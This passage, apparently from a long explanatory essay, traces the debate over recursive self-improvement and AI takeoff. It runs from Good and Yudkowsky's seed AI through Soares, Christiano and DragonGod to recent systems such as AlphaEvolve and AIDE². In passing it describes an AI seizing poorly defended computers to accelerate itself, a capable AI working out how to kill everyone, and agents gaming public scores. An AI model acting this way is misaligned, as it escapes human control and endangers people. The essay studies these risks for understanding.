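# Does recursive self-improvement still matter when AI is trained by gradient descent?

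## What was the original idea of an AI that improves itself?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. The idea dates from the 1960s and underlies many arguments that AI could quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call this transition the takeoff. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. A hard takeoff, or "foom", lasts hours to weeks and happens inside a single system or project. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate took place, also counts an expansion over months as hard.

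Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can mean two different things. In the older sense, a program reads and rewrites its own source code, the human-readable instructions that make it up. In the newer sense, AI systems take over the work of an AI laboratory and build the next model. The first person to argue that an AI could improve itself did not have exactly either version in mind.

### Good's argument

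I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has a definition, a premise and two conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
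4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 probably holds for the first round. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can probably design a better machine than the one they built. Step 4 also requires the second machine to design a better third, the third a better fourth, and so on, without the gains shrinking so fast that the series stalls. Good left this premise unstated. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, states it explicitly, describing a chain in which one AI creates a second and the second creates a third, each more capable at AI research than the last.

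Good thought such a machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good wrote about machines designing better machines. His four steps don't require a machine to modify itself, and an ultraintelligent machine that built its successor from scratch would satisfy them just as well.

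### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The self-editing version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to become smarter mainly by improving itself. Such an AI must understand its own source code, including the purpose of each part, and be able to rewrite that code without losing its original goals.

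The fullest account of why this would matter is in two blog posts by Yudkowsky, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, published on 1 and 2 December 2008. They were part of a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which the institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* in 2013.

He started from the idea that solving any problem draws on several layers of earlier work. He sorted these into five levels and admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary.

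| Level | In the human case | In a seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Building a bridge | Writing a better memory algorithm |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What the AI knows about algorithms |
| Metaknowledge | Science and mathematics, as ways of finding things out | The AI's methods of research |
| Cognitive | The brain's neural circuitry | The algorithms the AI runs on |
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | Human programmers at first, later the AI itself |

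Human progress has happened on the first three levels. People invented farming, which fed more specialists, and then science, which made discovery faster, but their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky thought most people underrate the cognitive level because they cannot see it at work in themselves. He suggested looking at a chimpanzee to see what happens when the brain's circuitry varies.

Suppose an AI has to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, which is an object-level problem like any other programming job. If the AI's own memory runs on X, it can replace X in its own code with the improved version, X+1, and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Its object-level work has then changed its cognitive level, so the AI is doing the job that natural selection did for humans. Yudkowsky reserved the term RSI for this. He objected to applying it to all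 of human history, arguing that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code are different things, whatever one concludes about how each would go.

He illustrated the effect of closing such a loop with a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest. The total received grows in a straight line, from $10 after one year to $300 after thirty. This is y = mt, where y is the total so far, t is time and m is a constant. If the owner instead buys more bonds with each payment, the total grows at a rate proportional to its current size, or dy/dt = my. The solution is an exponential curve, y = e^(mt). At 10 percent a year, the reinvested bond earns about $1,645 over the same thirty years.

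Yudkowsky used equations like these to explain why he would not extend past trends into the future, because the future would contain a new feedback loop. He did not believe the equations could describe a real self-improving AI.

### Why he expected a fizzle or an explosion

A feedback loop can produce almost no progress, and Yudkowsky gave two examples. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on itself speeds it up once, by perhaps 50 percent, but repeating the process doesn't make it any faster. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved some of them, used the better rules to make a few more improvements, and then stopped improving. Both programs were designed by people and had far too little intelligence of their own to keep improving themselves.

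So he expected a young AI to stall if its programmers left it alone. They would have to keep improving it through ordinary research until its own improvements were large enough to set off further ones. He compared this threshold to the one in a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. His figures were 0.9994 and 1.0006. After ten thousand rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about a four-hundredth of its original size and the second has grown about four hundredfold.

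A self-improving AI would involve a chain of such processes, each feeding the next and the last feeding back into the first. Yudkowsky argued that this should "either flatline or blow up". Progress would continue at a pace people could follow only if the returns to each improvement diminished at exactly the right rate, a possibility he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky supported this with history. Natural selection, with roughly constant pressure and no insight, improved brains at a steady or rising pace, with no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level. Human brains, which stayed roughly the same, then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential pace or faster. He could not see how joining two such processes in a loop would produce slow, steady progress. He did allow that these trends might change just beyond the range we have seen, or that intelligent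 design of minds might meet diminishing returns where evolution did not.

He thought recursive self-improvement was the biggest reason to expect a hard takeoff, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Another was a sudden increase in computing power. An AI that was improving itself too slowly to matter might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more machines, and so pass the critical point without any new ideas.

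Readers immediately challenged the claim in *Hard Takeoff* that a soft takeoff is unlikely. One asked how Yudkowsky could know this when he also said that nobody could predict the course of the process in numbers. He answered that these are separate problems, since one can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing where the asteroid will go. He said that the speeds humans find comfortable are a small part of all possible speeds, much as livable temperatures are rare in the universe. The same reader replied that an AI's speed would not be drawn at random from all possible speeds, because people would do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and afterwards it would still depend on the human economy for parts.

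As a different reader pointed out, the constant m in dy/dt = my can take any value. The quantity doubles about every ten years if m is 0.07 per year and about every day if m is 0.7 per day, and the equation sets no boundary between slow growth and fast growth. The keyhole claim therefore rests on the historical argument and on a judgement about how wide the human range is. Economists' models of AI research have since made it possible to test the claim with numbers.

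Hanson mainly disputed the idea that the explosion would be local. In *Friendly Teams*, two weeks before Yudkowsky's posts, he had considered Douglas Engelbart, whose group in California built tools to help its members build better tools. In 1968 the group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It looked like the small team most likely to pull away from everyone else by improving its own means of improvement, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson explained that an effective tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He thought minds were similar, and later compared them to cities, whose parts depend on each other in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's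 tools never changed the brains of the people who used them, so the improvements did not feed back into the intelligence that produced them.

### Gradient descent, weights and training code

Both men were arguing about an AI that did not exist, and the systems that were later built are neural networks, which work differently from a seed AI. A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and puts out other numbers, which a computer can turn into words or images. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. A large network has billions of them, and training sets their values rather than a programmer. The training method, called gradient descent, adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on examples or raises its score on tasks.

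A network with a single weight shows how a step works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight of 3, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 10. The network outputs 6, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error, or how steeply it changes as the weight changes, as 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error, so the training program raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, here 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 3.8. The output becomes 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 4.28 and cuts the squared error to about 2.07. After enough steps, the weight settles near 5, which gives the correct answer.

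Training a language model does this to billions of weights at once. At first, the examples are ordinary text and the correct answer is the next word. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* notes that models develop sophisticated capabilities just by learning to predict the next word.

Nobody typed in the 5, but somebody wrote the program that found it and decided that the network should multiply its input by one weight. The training code consists of the programs, design choices and data pipelines that produce the weights. People and AIs can read it, but most of what a trained network can do is in its weights. A seed AI could find the passage of text containing its memory algorithm and replace it, but a trained network has no such passage because whatever it uses to remember is spread across a large set of numbers.

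LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* says that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to improve itself, but that neural networks would probably find this harder than seed AIs because they were not designed for it. It says the same of Cyc, a huge project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suspected that a real AI's code would be short and already close to optimal, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own neurons. If so, rewriting the code would improve the AI little. He added that the AI could still build a better AI, but that the "self" part of self-improvement might not work. Another commenter thought that if an AI can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether the result is called "self".

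### What RSI means now

Current usage has mostly followed that second reader. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes leading companies using their own systems to speed up research, so that each generation of AI helps build the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) calls this handover of research work "AI R&D automation", and says that people often use RSI to mean full automation, when the process needs no human intervention. Journalists use the term similarly. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, explains it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a broader definition that includes cases where humans do almost all the work.

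Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of RSI depends on what the AI changes, namely its own cognitive algorithms, whereas the primer's depends on how much of the work people still do. A program that rewrote its own memory code while a programmer approved every edit would count as RSI under Yudkowsky's definition but not under the primer's. A laboratory run entirely by AI agents that trained a new network from scratch for each generation, without ever altering their own weights, would count under the primer's definition, but "rewriting its own source code" would describe it poorly. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the agents would be working at the metacognitive level of their successor rather than their own, which is closer to Good's machines designing better machines.

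Recursive self-improvement, as the primer defines it, had not arrived by the end of November 2026, because people still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. Scribner reported that in September researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that training new models had become more automated and was getting close to recursive self-improvement.

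## Did the case for an intelligence explosion depend on an AI editing its own code?

Researchers got from the programs of 2008 to today's AI by training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. If the case for an intelligence explosion depended on a seed AI, one that edits its own code, then it was about a technology that nobody has built.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a version of this with Yudkowsky in a 2021 debate. They discussed whether the early writing on RSI relied too much on one powerful abstraction, an optimisation process applied to itself. Ngo thought such abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, persuaded him that AI would make a lot of progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

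Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson, and had missed a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong. A company could use 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem and get powerful abilities "without RSI". Yudkowsky called his mistake a correct argument about the wrong subject, like worrying about how an app will cope with a million users when the company is about to fail because it can't hire programmers. Ngo answered that the old argument was incorrect because it relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would come along and make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said the lesson was to state such premises out loud.

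But he also thought Ngo had misread him. He said he had always presented self-improvement as how a sufficiently capable AI would go far beyond human level, never as how AI would reach human level.

### What Soares keeps and what he gives up

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the fullest defence in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), which his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's outline. Soares put Ngo's criticism more bluntly than Ngo had, asking why Yudkowsky spent so much time on recursive self-improvement and whether that suggested poor reasoning about AI.

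Soares answered that when he joined the field in 2013 or 2014, people were still saying that human-level AI was impossible, that it could not exceed humans by much, or that it would naturally be good. One opponent he named, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, to continue at its usual pace even after AIs had joined the research. Another was Hanson, who, as Soares understood him, thought that human power lies in culture and that a superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity.

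Self-improvement was a reply to both. If AIs do the research, its pace depends on how capable they are, so there is no reason to expect the old pace to continue. If they can improve their own thinking, they are not limited to what human culture has accumulated. Soares concludes, and still maintains, that a sufficiently smart AI will "rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust". He says "expect seed AI" was never the important conclusion, although he believes seed AI was Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning took off.

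An argument like this needs only one workable route to an intelligence explosion, and it still holds if AI takes a different one. However, the route has to be fast enough. In a comment on the post, the LessWrong writer DragonGod objected that a hard takeoff does not follow from self-improvement unless the returns to self-improvement increase.

Christiano thought Soares had been unfair to Hanson. In *The Age of Em*, his book about computer emulations of human brains, Hanson speculated that within a few years of the first emulations, other AI systems would be doubling their own productivity in weeks. So Hanson expected self-improvement too, but thought other upheavals would come first.

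Soares conceded that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go, and he credited people who did better, such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2003, no approach to AI worked well, including deep learning, so it seemed that progress would have to wait until someone understood intelligence and could then build a small, clean seed AI. As late as January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would go all the way at 10 to 40 percent.

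He also conceded that self-improvement might come late. The first very capable AI could have a mind so complicated and untidy that it would work out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before working out how to improve itself. He still saw a decent chance that self-improvement would matter early. But the concession considerably weakens the argument as a forecast, because it leaves open what happens first, which anyone preparing for advanced AI needs to know.

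### What AlphaZero does and does not show

Soares believed that events had vindicated the argument, and he cited AlphaZero as an example. In 2017, this DeepMind program learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Yudkowsky had made the same case with AlphaGo Zero, the version between them. DeepMind discarded the openings and tactics that people had developed over centuries, and the program played better without them after three days of training. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any professional could. As Yudkowsky read Hanson, a lab's dependence on accumulated human knowledge and on parts developed elsewhere in the economy should have prevented a jump like this. Yudkowsky admitted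 that he would not have predicted it either.

This is good evidence that human culture does not limit skill, at least in Go. It is also evidence that rapid progress does not require an AI to edit its own code. DeepMind's staff wrote the training code, and gradient descent adjusted the weights using the program's games against itself. One reader suggested that self-play is a kind of recursive self-improvement, since the program's opponent improves as the program does. Another replied that the program was improving only its training environment.

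AlphaGo is much weaker evidence about research. Go has exact rules, games cost almost nothing to play, and every game ends with an undisputed winner. A researcher has to choose a question, run experiments that may be slow and expensive, and decide what an ambiguous result means. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo pointed out that AIs far less general than people had expected had already solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess. If so, superhuman play at a board game is little evidence of how close an AI is to doing science. Another reader noted that Go was not a competitive industry, and that large jumps are less likely where many companies are working hard on a problem.

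AlphaZero is therefore evidence that AI can far exceed people at a task, but not evidence of how quickly a general AI would improve. It is also harder to argue that AI could far exceed people at all tasks at once. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain.

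### What the Singularity Institute planned to build

A reader who reviewed the post thought Soares had left out an important point, that MIRI intended to build a seed AI as well as use the idea to win arguments with Kurzweil and Hanson. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and the reviewer quoted its website from about 2006, which asked for money to begin a project "to create recursively self-improving AI".

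Other records support this for the early years. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) assumed a seed AI as the method. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 to 2006. MIRI (2024) says that its founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such an AI safe.

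The institute changed the wording on its tax forms in 2007, the year before the main debate with Hanson, and spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community and a research field. But the reviewer also quoted a 2011 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in their book. In that debate, Yudkowsky jokingly called his organisation the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He described a small team that combines its own insights with published ones, goes into a basement, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

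People still disagree about what MIRI planned in the years after that. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later LessWrong post, criticises what its author takes to be MIRI's plan of about 2013, to build a world-altering AI itself. A commenter who had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade remembered a different plan, which was to work on the technical problem, build a field around it, and help the people who would make the big decisions think more clearly. After rereading the old discussions, however, the commenter was more convinced that some people really had wanted to build such an AI.

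The reviewer has the stronger case. Soares said he was not around in 2008, and the records show that people planned to build seed AI as well as using it as an example. This affects how far to trust those people's forecasts about which kind of AI will come next, but it does not make the argument invalid, since people can intend to build a machine and also reason correctly about what it would do.

### Why would AI be unusually good at AI research?

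In his early work, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect self-improvement to start before AI had changed much else. He thought people were bad at programming relative to their general intelligence. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* quotes, he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. An AI could have the equivalent for code, which he called a "codic cortex".

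In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that a codic cortex would let an AI see code rather than write it. A person reading a program for noughts and crosses goes through it line by line and works out what the whole program does. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and would notice a missing check as directly as a person sees an edge. One way to build it would be to run each line on about a hundred chosen inputs and a thousand random ones, to give the AI a picture of what the line does.

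A seed AI might beat people at programming before it matched them in general. Since programming is the skill it needs to work on itself, recursive self-improvement could start while the AI was still unimpressive at most jobs.

The Foresight Institute's writer thought this unlikely, because programming well requires general intelligence. The writer added that an AI at the level of an average human would know as much about how AI works as an average human does, "which is nothing", but would have to outdo a whole sector of brilliant specialists to improve itself significantly. Yudkowsky had also included the idea in a 2002 book chapter, but he later wrote on his website that he no longer considered that chapter's theory useful for building an AI from scratch.

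In his reply to Soares, Christiano added evidence from systems that companies had built. AI models had learned to write code much as people do, with similar styles and tools, and their coding had improved alongside their other abilities. Language models take in a whole file at once, a little like Yudkowsky's description, but they read ordinary prose the same way.

Christiano regarded improving AI as one task among many. If AI were equally good at every task, it would overtake people at this one at the same time as the others. He expected its abilities to be uneven, and guessed that it would be superhuman at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, though he said he had made the range up. He also expected AI to take over research gradually. If it did half the work instantly while people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. He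 contrasted this with what he took to be the view of Yudkowsky and Soares.

| | Christiano's view | Yudkowsky and Soares's view, as Christiano understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeoff | AI already speeds up research and does a lot of other valuable work | People do most of the research and the world looks much as it does now |
| What starts it | No single event, since the pace has been rising for some time | Probably one innovation that takes AI past a threshold |
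| Who benefits from the improvements | Many companies, as with ordinary research | Mainly the project whose AI made them |
| How long it takes | Years | A very short time compared with human research |

The threshold is the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison. An AI crosses it when k, the number of further improvements that each improvement lets it find, rises above 1. Christiano thought even weak systems could have a k above 1 and that the important question was how long each round takes. If k is 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds, which takes about seven years if a round lasts a year and about a week if it lasts a day.

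His gradual takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. He gave a reasonable probability to the world economy doubling in a single year before it had ever doubled in four years, but a very low probability to a takeoff that lasted weeks or came from a small team. He also expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median estimate was about $1 trillion.

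Soares replied that he did not expect Christiano's gradual world either, but his reasons had little to do with self-improvement. Natural selection had pushed human ancestors past some threshold, after which another process produced most of the gains, and he thought a similar shock could happen with AI. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, and apologised. He still thought AI would probably modify itself to some extent, although this would be easier to start in a clean design than in a "huge opaque model". He said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter by themselves.

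Another participant defended the idea of thresholds by pointing out that humans did not evolve separate abilities for astrophysics and biochemistry. The same brains took up all the sciences within a few centuries, so an AI that can do one science may soon be able to do them all. This supports expecting sudden change but counts against the codic cortex, because the AI would then gain the ability to do AI research along with the other sciences rather than before them.

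### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that their argument does not require an AI to improve itself recursively, though they think it "decently likely" that one will. The argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly.

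They now treat self-improvement as one possible threshold among perhaps a dozen, and they describe it as AIs building smarter AIs rather than one AI rewriting itself. Their main evidence for thresholds is again the human brain, which has a similar gross anatomy to a chimpanzee's but is three or four times the size. Speed matters to them because it affects how much warning people get. Hominids had existed for millions of years before any of them got halfway to the moon, and the rest of the trip took two days.

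Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that progress has been smooth so far on one measure. The research organisation METR tracks the length of the tasks that AIs can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially for several years. The supplement notes that OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. That is more than six triplings, and METR's curve shows no break like the one between chimpanzees and humans. They answer that nobody knows where the thresholds are, and that AI may still lack something else, such as long-term memory. This is possible, but it makes their view hard to test before a threshold is crossed, whereas Christiano's view predicts what people should see along the way.

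### History and prediction

The documents mostly show what MIRI's founders intended. The founders planned to build a seed AI, and they also used the idea to argue for a broader conclusion that did not depend on one. Their old plans cannot settle the prediction of whether AI will improve AI research gradually, along with everything else, or suddenly after some threshold. By 2022, neither Soares nor Christiano based his answer to that question on an AI that edits its own code.

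## Can a network trained by gradient descent improve itself?

DragonGod, who had criticised Soares's post in a comment, asked on LessWrong in April 2023 whether self-improvement of the seed AI kind applies to deep learning. DragonGod answered "largely no", arguing that a trained network could not rewrite itself as Yudkowsky had described, and that it would gain little even if it could.

### Can an AI edit what it has learned?

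A trained network's weights, unlike a seed AI's code, don't divide into parts that an AI could replace one at a time. DragonGod doubted that even good tools for inspecting networks would let an AI find a flaw in its own weights and design something better. An AI might eventually learn to do this, but probably long after AI had become able to transform or endanger the world.

That leaves a slower loop, in which an AI helps to train its successor. A seed AI could test a new memory algorithm almost for free, but large models were already costing tens of millions of dollars or more to train. One commenter guessed that searching for a much better design would take several thousand training runs at $2 million or more each, or many billions of dollars in total, and concluded that foom could not happen without far more compute.

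Another reader disagreed with DragonGod about what counts as an AI's source code. In this reader's view, the weights are like compiled code, the machine-readable file that a computer produces from a program and that programmers rarely edit by hand. The source code is the training code plus the scaffold, which is the ordinary software that turns a trained model into an agent. An AI can read and rewrite both. This is correct, and it removes the objection that an AI has nothing to edit. But compiling a program usually takes minutes, whereas turning new training code into a new frontier model takes a full training run, so DragonGod's point about cost still holds.

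A few readers thought AIs might learn to edit weights directly, since AI had already learned to predict how proteins fold and might also learn to predict what a change to a network's weights would do. DragonGod found this fanciful, because working out which way to move a weight requires examples with correct answers and the same calculation that gradient descent already performs. Another reader thought it might be possible but expected ordinary further training to take fewer resources.

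### Would better code make much difference?

DragonGod replied that rewriting the training code would not gain much. Many problems need disproportionately more computation as they get bigger, and no algorithm can avoid this. For example, any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows faster than the list. DragonGod thought that intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems, has limits of the same kind.

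With 1,000 times as much compute, an AI can handle problems ten times as large if the work grows with the cube of the problem's size (n³). If the work doubles with each unit of size (2ⁿ), the same increase only takes the AI from size 100 to about size 110. DragonGod had heard, but not checked, that the work neural networks need to find approximate solutions grows roughly as n³. The measured scaling laws of language models also show diminishing returns, since each further cut in prediction error takes a larger increase in data and compute.

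One reply argued that an AI could build tools for itself, as people have done for 3SAT. 3SAT is a puzzle about whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With 50 choices there are about a thousand trillion combinations. People are very bad at this unaided, so they built computers and then programs called constraint solvers, which are enormously faster. The puzzle is probably still exponentially hard in the worst case, but people with solvers can solve far more of these puzzles than people without.

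A reviewer of DragonGod's draft objected to the use of scaling laws because they measure how well a model predicts one step at a time. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, that rises to about 90 percent. Research takes many steps, so a small gain in prediction could produce a large gain in research ability.

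DragonGod replied to the 3SAT example that the complexity argument was about speed and did not put a ceiling on intelligence. But the argument doesn't determine the speed either, because complexity theory describes how ability depends on compute, not how quickly compute grows. Under the 2ⁿ rule, the AI can handle a problem one unit larger each time its compute doubles, so it gains a unit a year if compute doubles every year and a unit a day if compute doubles every day. A more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more compute, up to whatever limit the problem sets. Nobody has shown that today's methods are close to that limit, and the fact that people learn from far less text than language models do suggests that the methods are not. DragonGod acknowledged in a footnote that a fast takeoff could still happen if an AI's resources grew quickly enough.

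It is also unclear how much a unit is worth. Another reader pointed out that the step from apes to humans had enormous effects without a drastic increase in computing resources. DragonGod attributed much of humanity's later power to language, trade and a growing population.

DragonGod concluded that people should be considerably less confident in foom if they had expected it because of self-improvement and now expected advanced AI to come from deep learning. Many seemed as confident as before, which DragonGod found suspicious. This is a fair criticism of anyone who stopped expecting a seed AI but kept the timescale of hours to weeks. It has less force against Soares, whose main conclusion was that AI would far surpass people.

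DragonGod acknowledged that the post was a draft abandoned three months earlier, written without a technical grasp of machine learning, and that it didn't explain in detail why a network could never analyse another network as complex as itself. DragonGod also said the whole objection could fail if people automated the design of intelligent systems, which companies have been trying to do ever since.

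### The argument from childhood

bhauth, another LessWrong writer, was more optimistic about self-improvement in *AI self-improvement is possible* (2023). The post's main evidence is that children seem to do it. bhauth does not count ordinary learning from reward as self-improvement, and means cases where one part of a mind reshapes another.

Human children take longer to grow up than the young of any other animal, and they learn to walk and run later than most. A long childhood is an evolutionary disadvantage, so it must have some benefit. If humans were just born with a better network design and then learned from reward as other animals do, human children should learn faster than young animals. Artificial networks that end up performing best also tend to do well early in training, and gifted adults were usually ahead as children. Deeper networks might be slower to train, but they would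 also slow people's reactions, and human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of the same size. The only remaining possibility bhauth saw was that humans use self-improvement for some things that animals learn from reward. If so, a mind can start below human level and improve itself to that level.

bhauth then listed five ways in which one system could manage another network:

1. It can adjust the training settings, such as the size of each gradient descent step. Networks trained to do this had not beaten simple formulas.
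2. It can change how the parts of the network connect to each other.
3. It can change what the network learns from, for example by having a small network copy the outputs of a larger one. This works well.
4. It can write the network's weights directly. Researchers had found this difficult, with some success on networks that represent three-dimensional shapes.
5. It can give the network tools, such as a database or a way to run code.

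bhauth thought people use at least some of these methods. Someone who dismisses a loss as bad luck is choosing to learn less from it, which resembles the first. People also use notes and calculators.

Electronic signals travel about a million times as fast as signals in most of the brain's wiring, and transistors switch more than ten million times as fast as synapses. bhauth therefore expected that a fully parallel AI system would take between five minutes and one day to go through the equivalent of human development. That is about 7,000 to 2 million times as fast as a twenty-year childhood.

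The childhood step is the weakest part of bhauth's argument, because it works by elimination and leaves out some obvious alternatives. For example, human babies may be slow to walk simply because they are born early. One commenter pointed out that a baby born with more than half its adult brain size would need about three more months in the womb, and that the birth would probably kill the mother.

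The time estimate is also doubtful. It assumes that childhood is long because neurons are slow, but a toddler has to wait for the world to respond too, and so would an AI learning from real experiments. The estimate also requires enough hardware to run the whole network at once. If the hardware could process only a thousandth of it at a time, five minutes would become three and a half days, and one day would become almost three years. The estimate covers only the time needed to reach human ability, so it doesn't show that an AI would then far exceed it. The list of five methods is more credible, and AI developers now use several of them.

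### What AIs now change

In November 2026, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), sorted recent systems by what each round of improvement changes. These four are typical:

| What changes | System | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | R-Zero | One copy of a model sets problems that another copy can solve about half the time | Gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests, but got worse after several rounds |
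| Weights | SEAL | A model writes its own study material and training settings, and training then updates its weights | Accuracy on newly taught facts rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent |
| Training code | AlphaEvolve | Language models propose programs and an automatic test scores them | Sped up one calculation by 23 percent and cut the training time of Google's Gemini by about 1 percent |
| Scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent rewrites its own code, and an archive keeps the working versions | Score on a programming test rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent |

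None of these AIs reads its own weights and repairs them. Even in SEAL, the AI chooses what to train on and gradient descent makes the changes. DragonGod's doubt about direct editing has therefore held up so far, but it matters less than it seemed to in 2023, because AIs can work on everything around the weights. AlphaEvolve comes closest to an AI improving itself, since it uses Gemini models and sped up Gemini's training. The gain was small, about one day saved in a hundred-day training run.

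### Weco's AIDE²

The most closely documented recent case is AIDE², which changes only the scaffold. The start-up Weco AI announced it in July 2026, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) described it in full in September.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a small model, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. It sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's own code and proposes a rewrite. The system runs the rewritten agent on the whole set of tasks and grades it on private data that the inner agent never sees. If the grade beats the best so far, the rewrite becomes the version the outer agent edits next. The private grade makes it harder to succeed by gaming the public score, and the fixed budget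 prevents an agent from improving its grade just by spending more.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Accepted rewrites are weak evidence by themselves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if the scores contain independent random noise, a loop like this that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each new record will accept about four of them on average. Better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. On one of these, a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks in the loop, both of the improved agents that Weco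 tested found nearly the same solution in all three attempts, while the original and the production agent each found a comparable one at most once.

The changes were the kind a good engineer might make. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, but the new one kept several strategies going and switched when progress stalled. It also summarised its history instead of rereading all of it, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Some changes did nothing; for example, a new rule for avoiding lucky scores never altered the agent's choice in any test run.

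The underlying language models stayed the same throughout. AIDE² shows that an AI can find better ways to use a trained network, sometimes faster than a human team can.

### Did it get better at improving?

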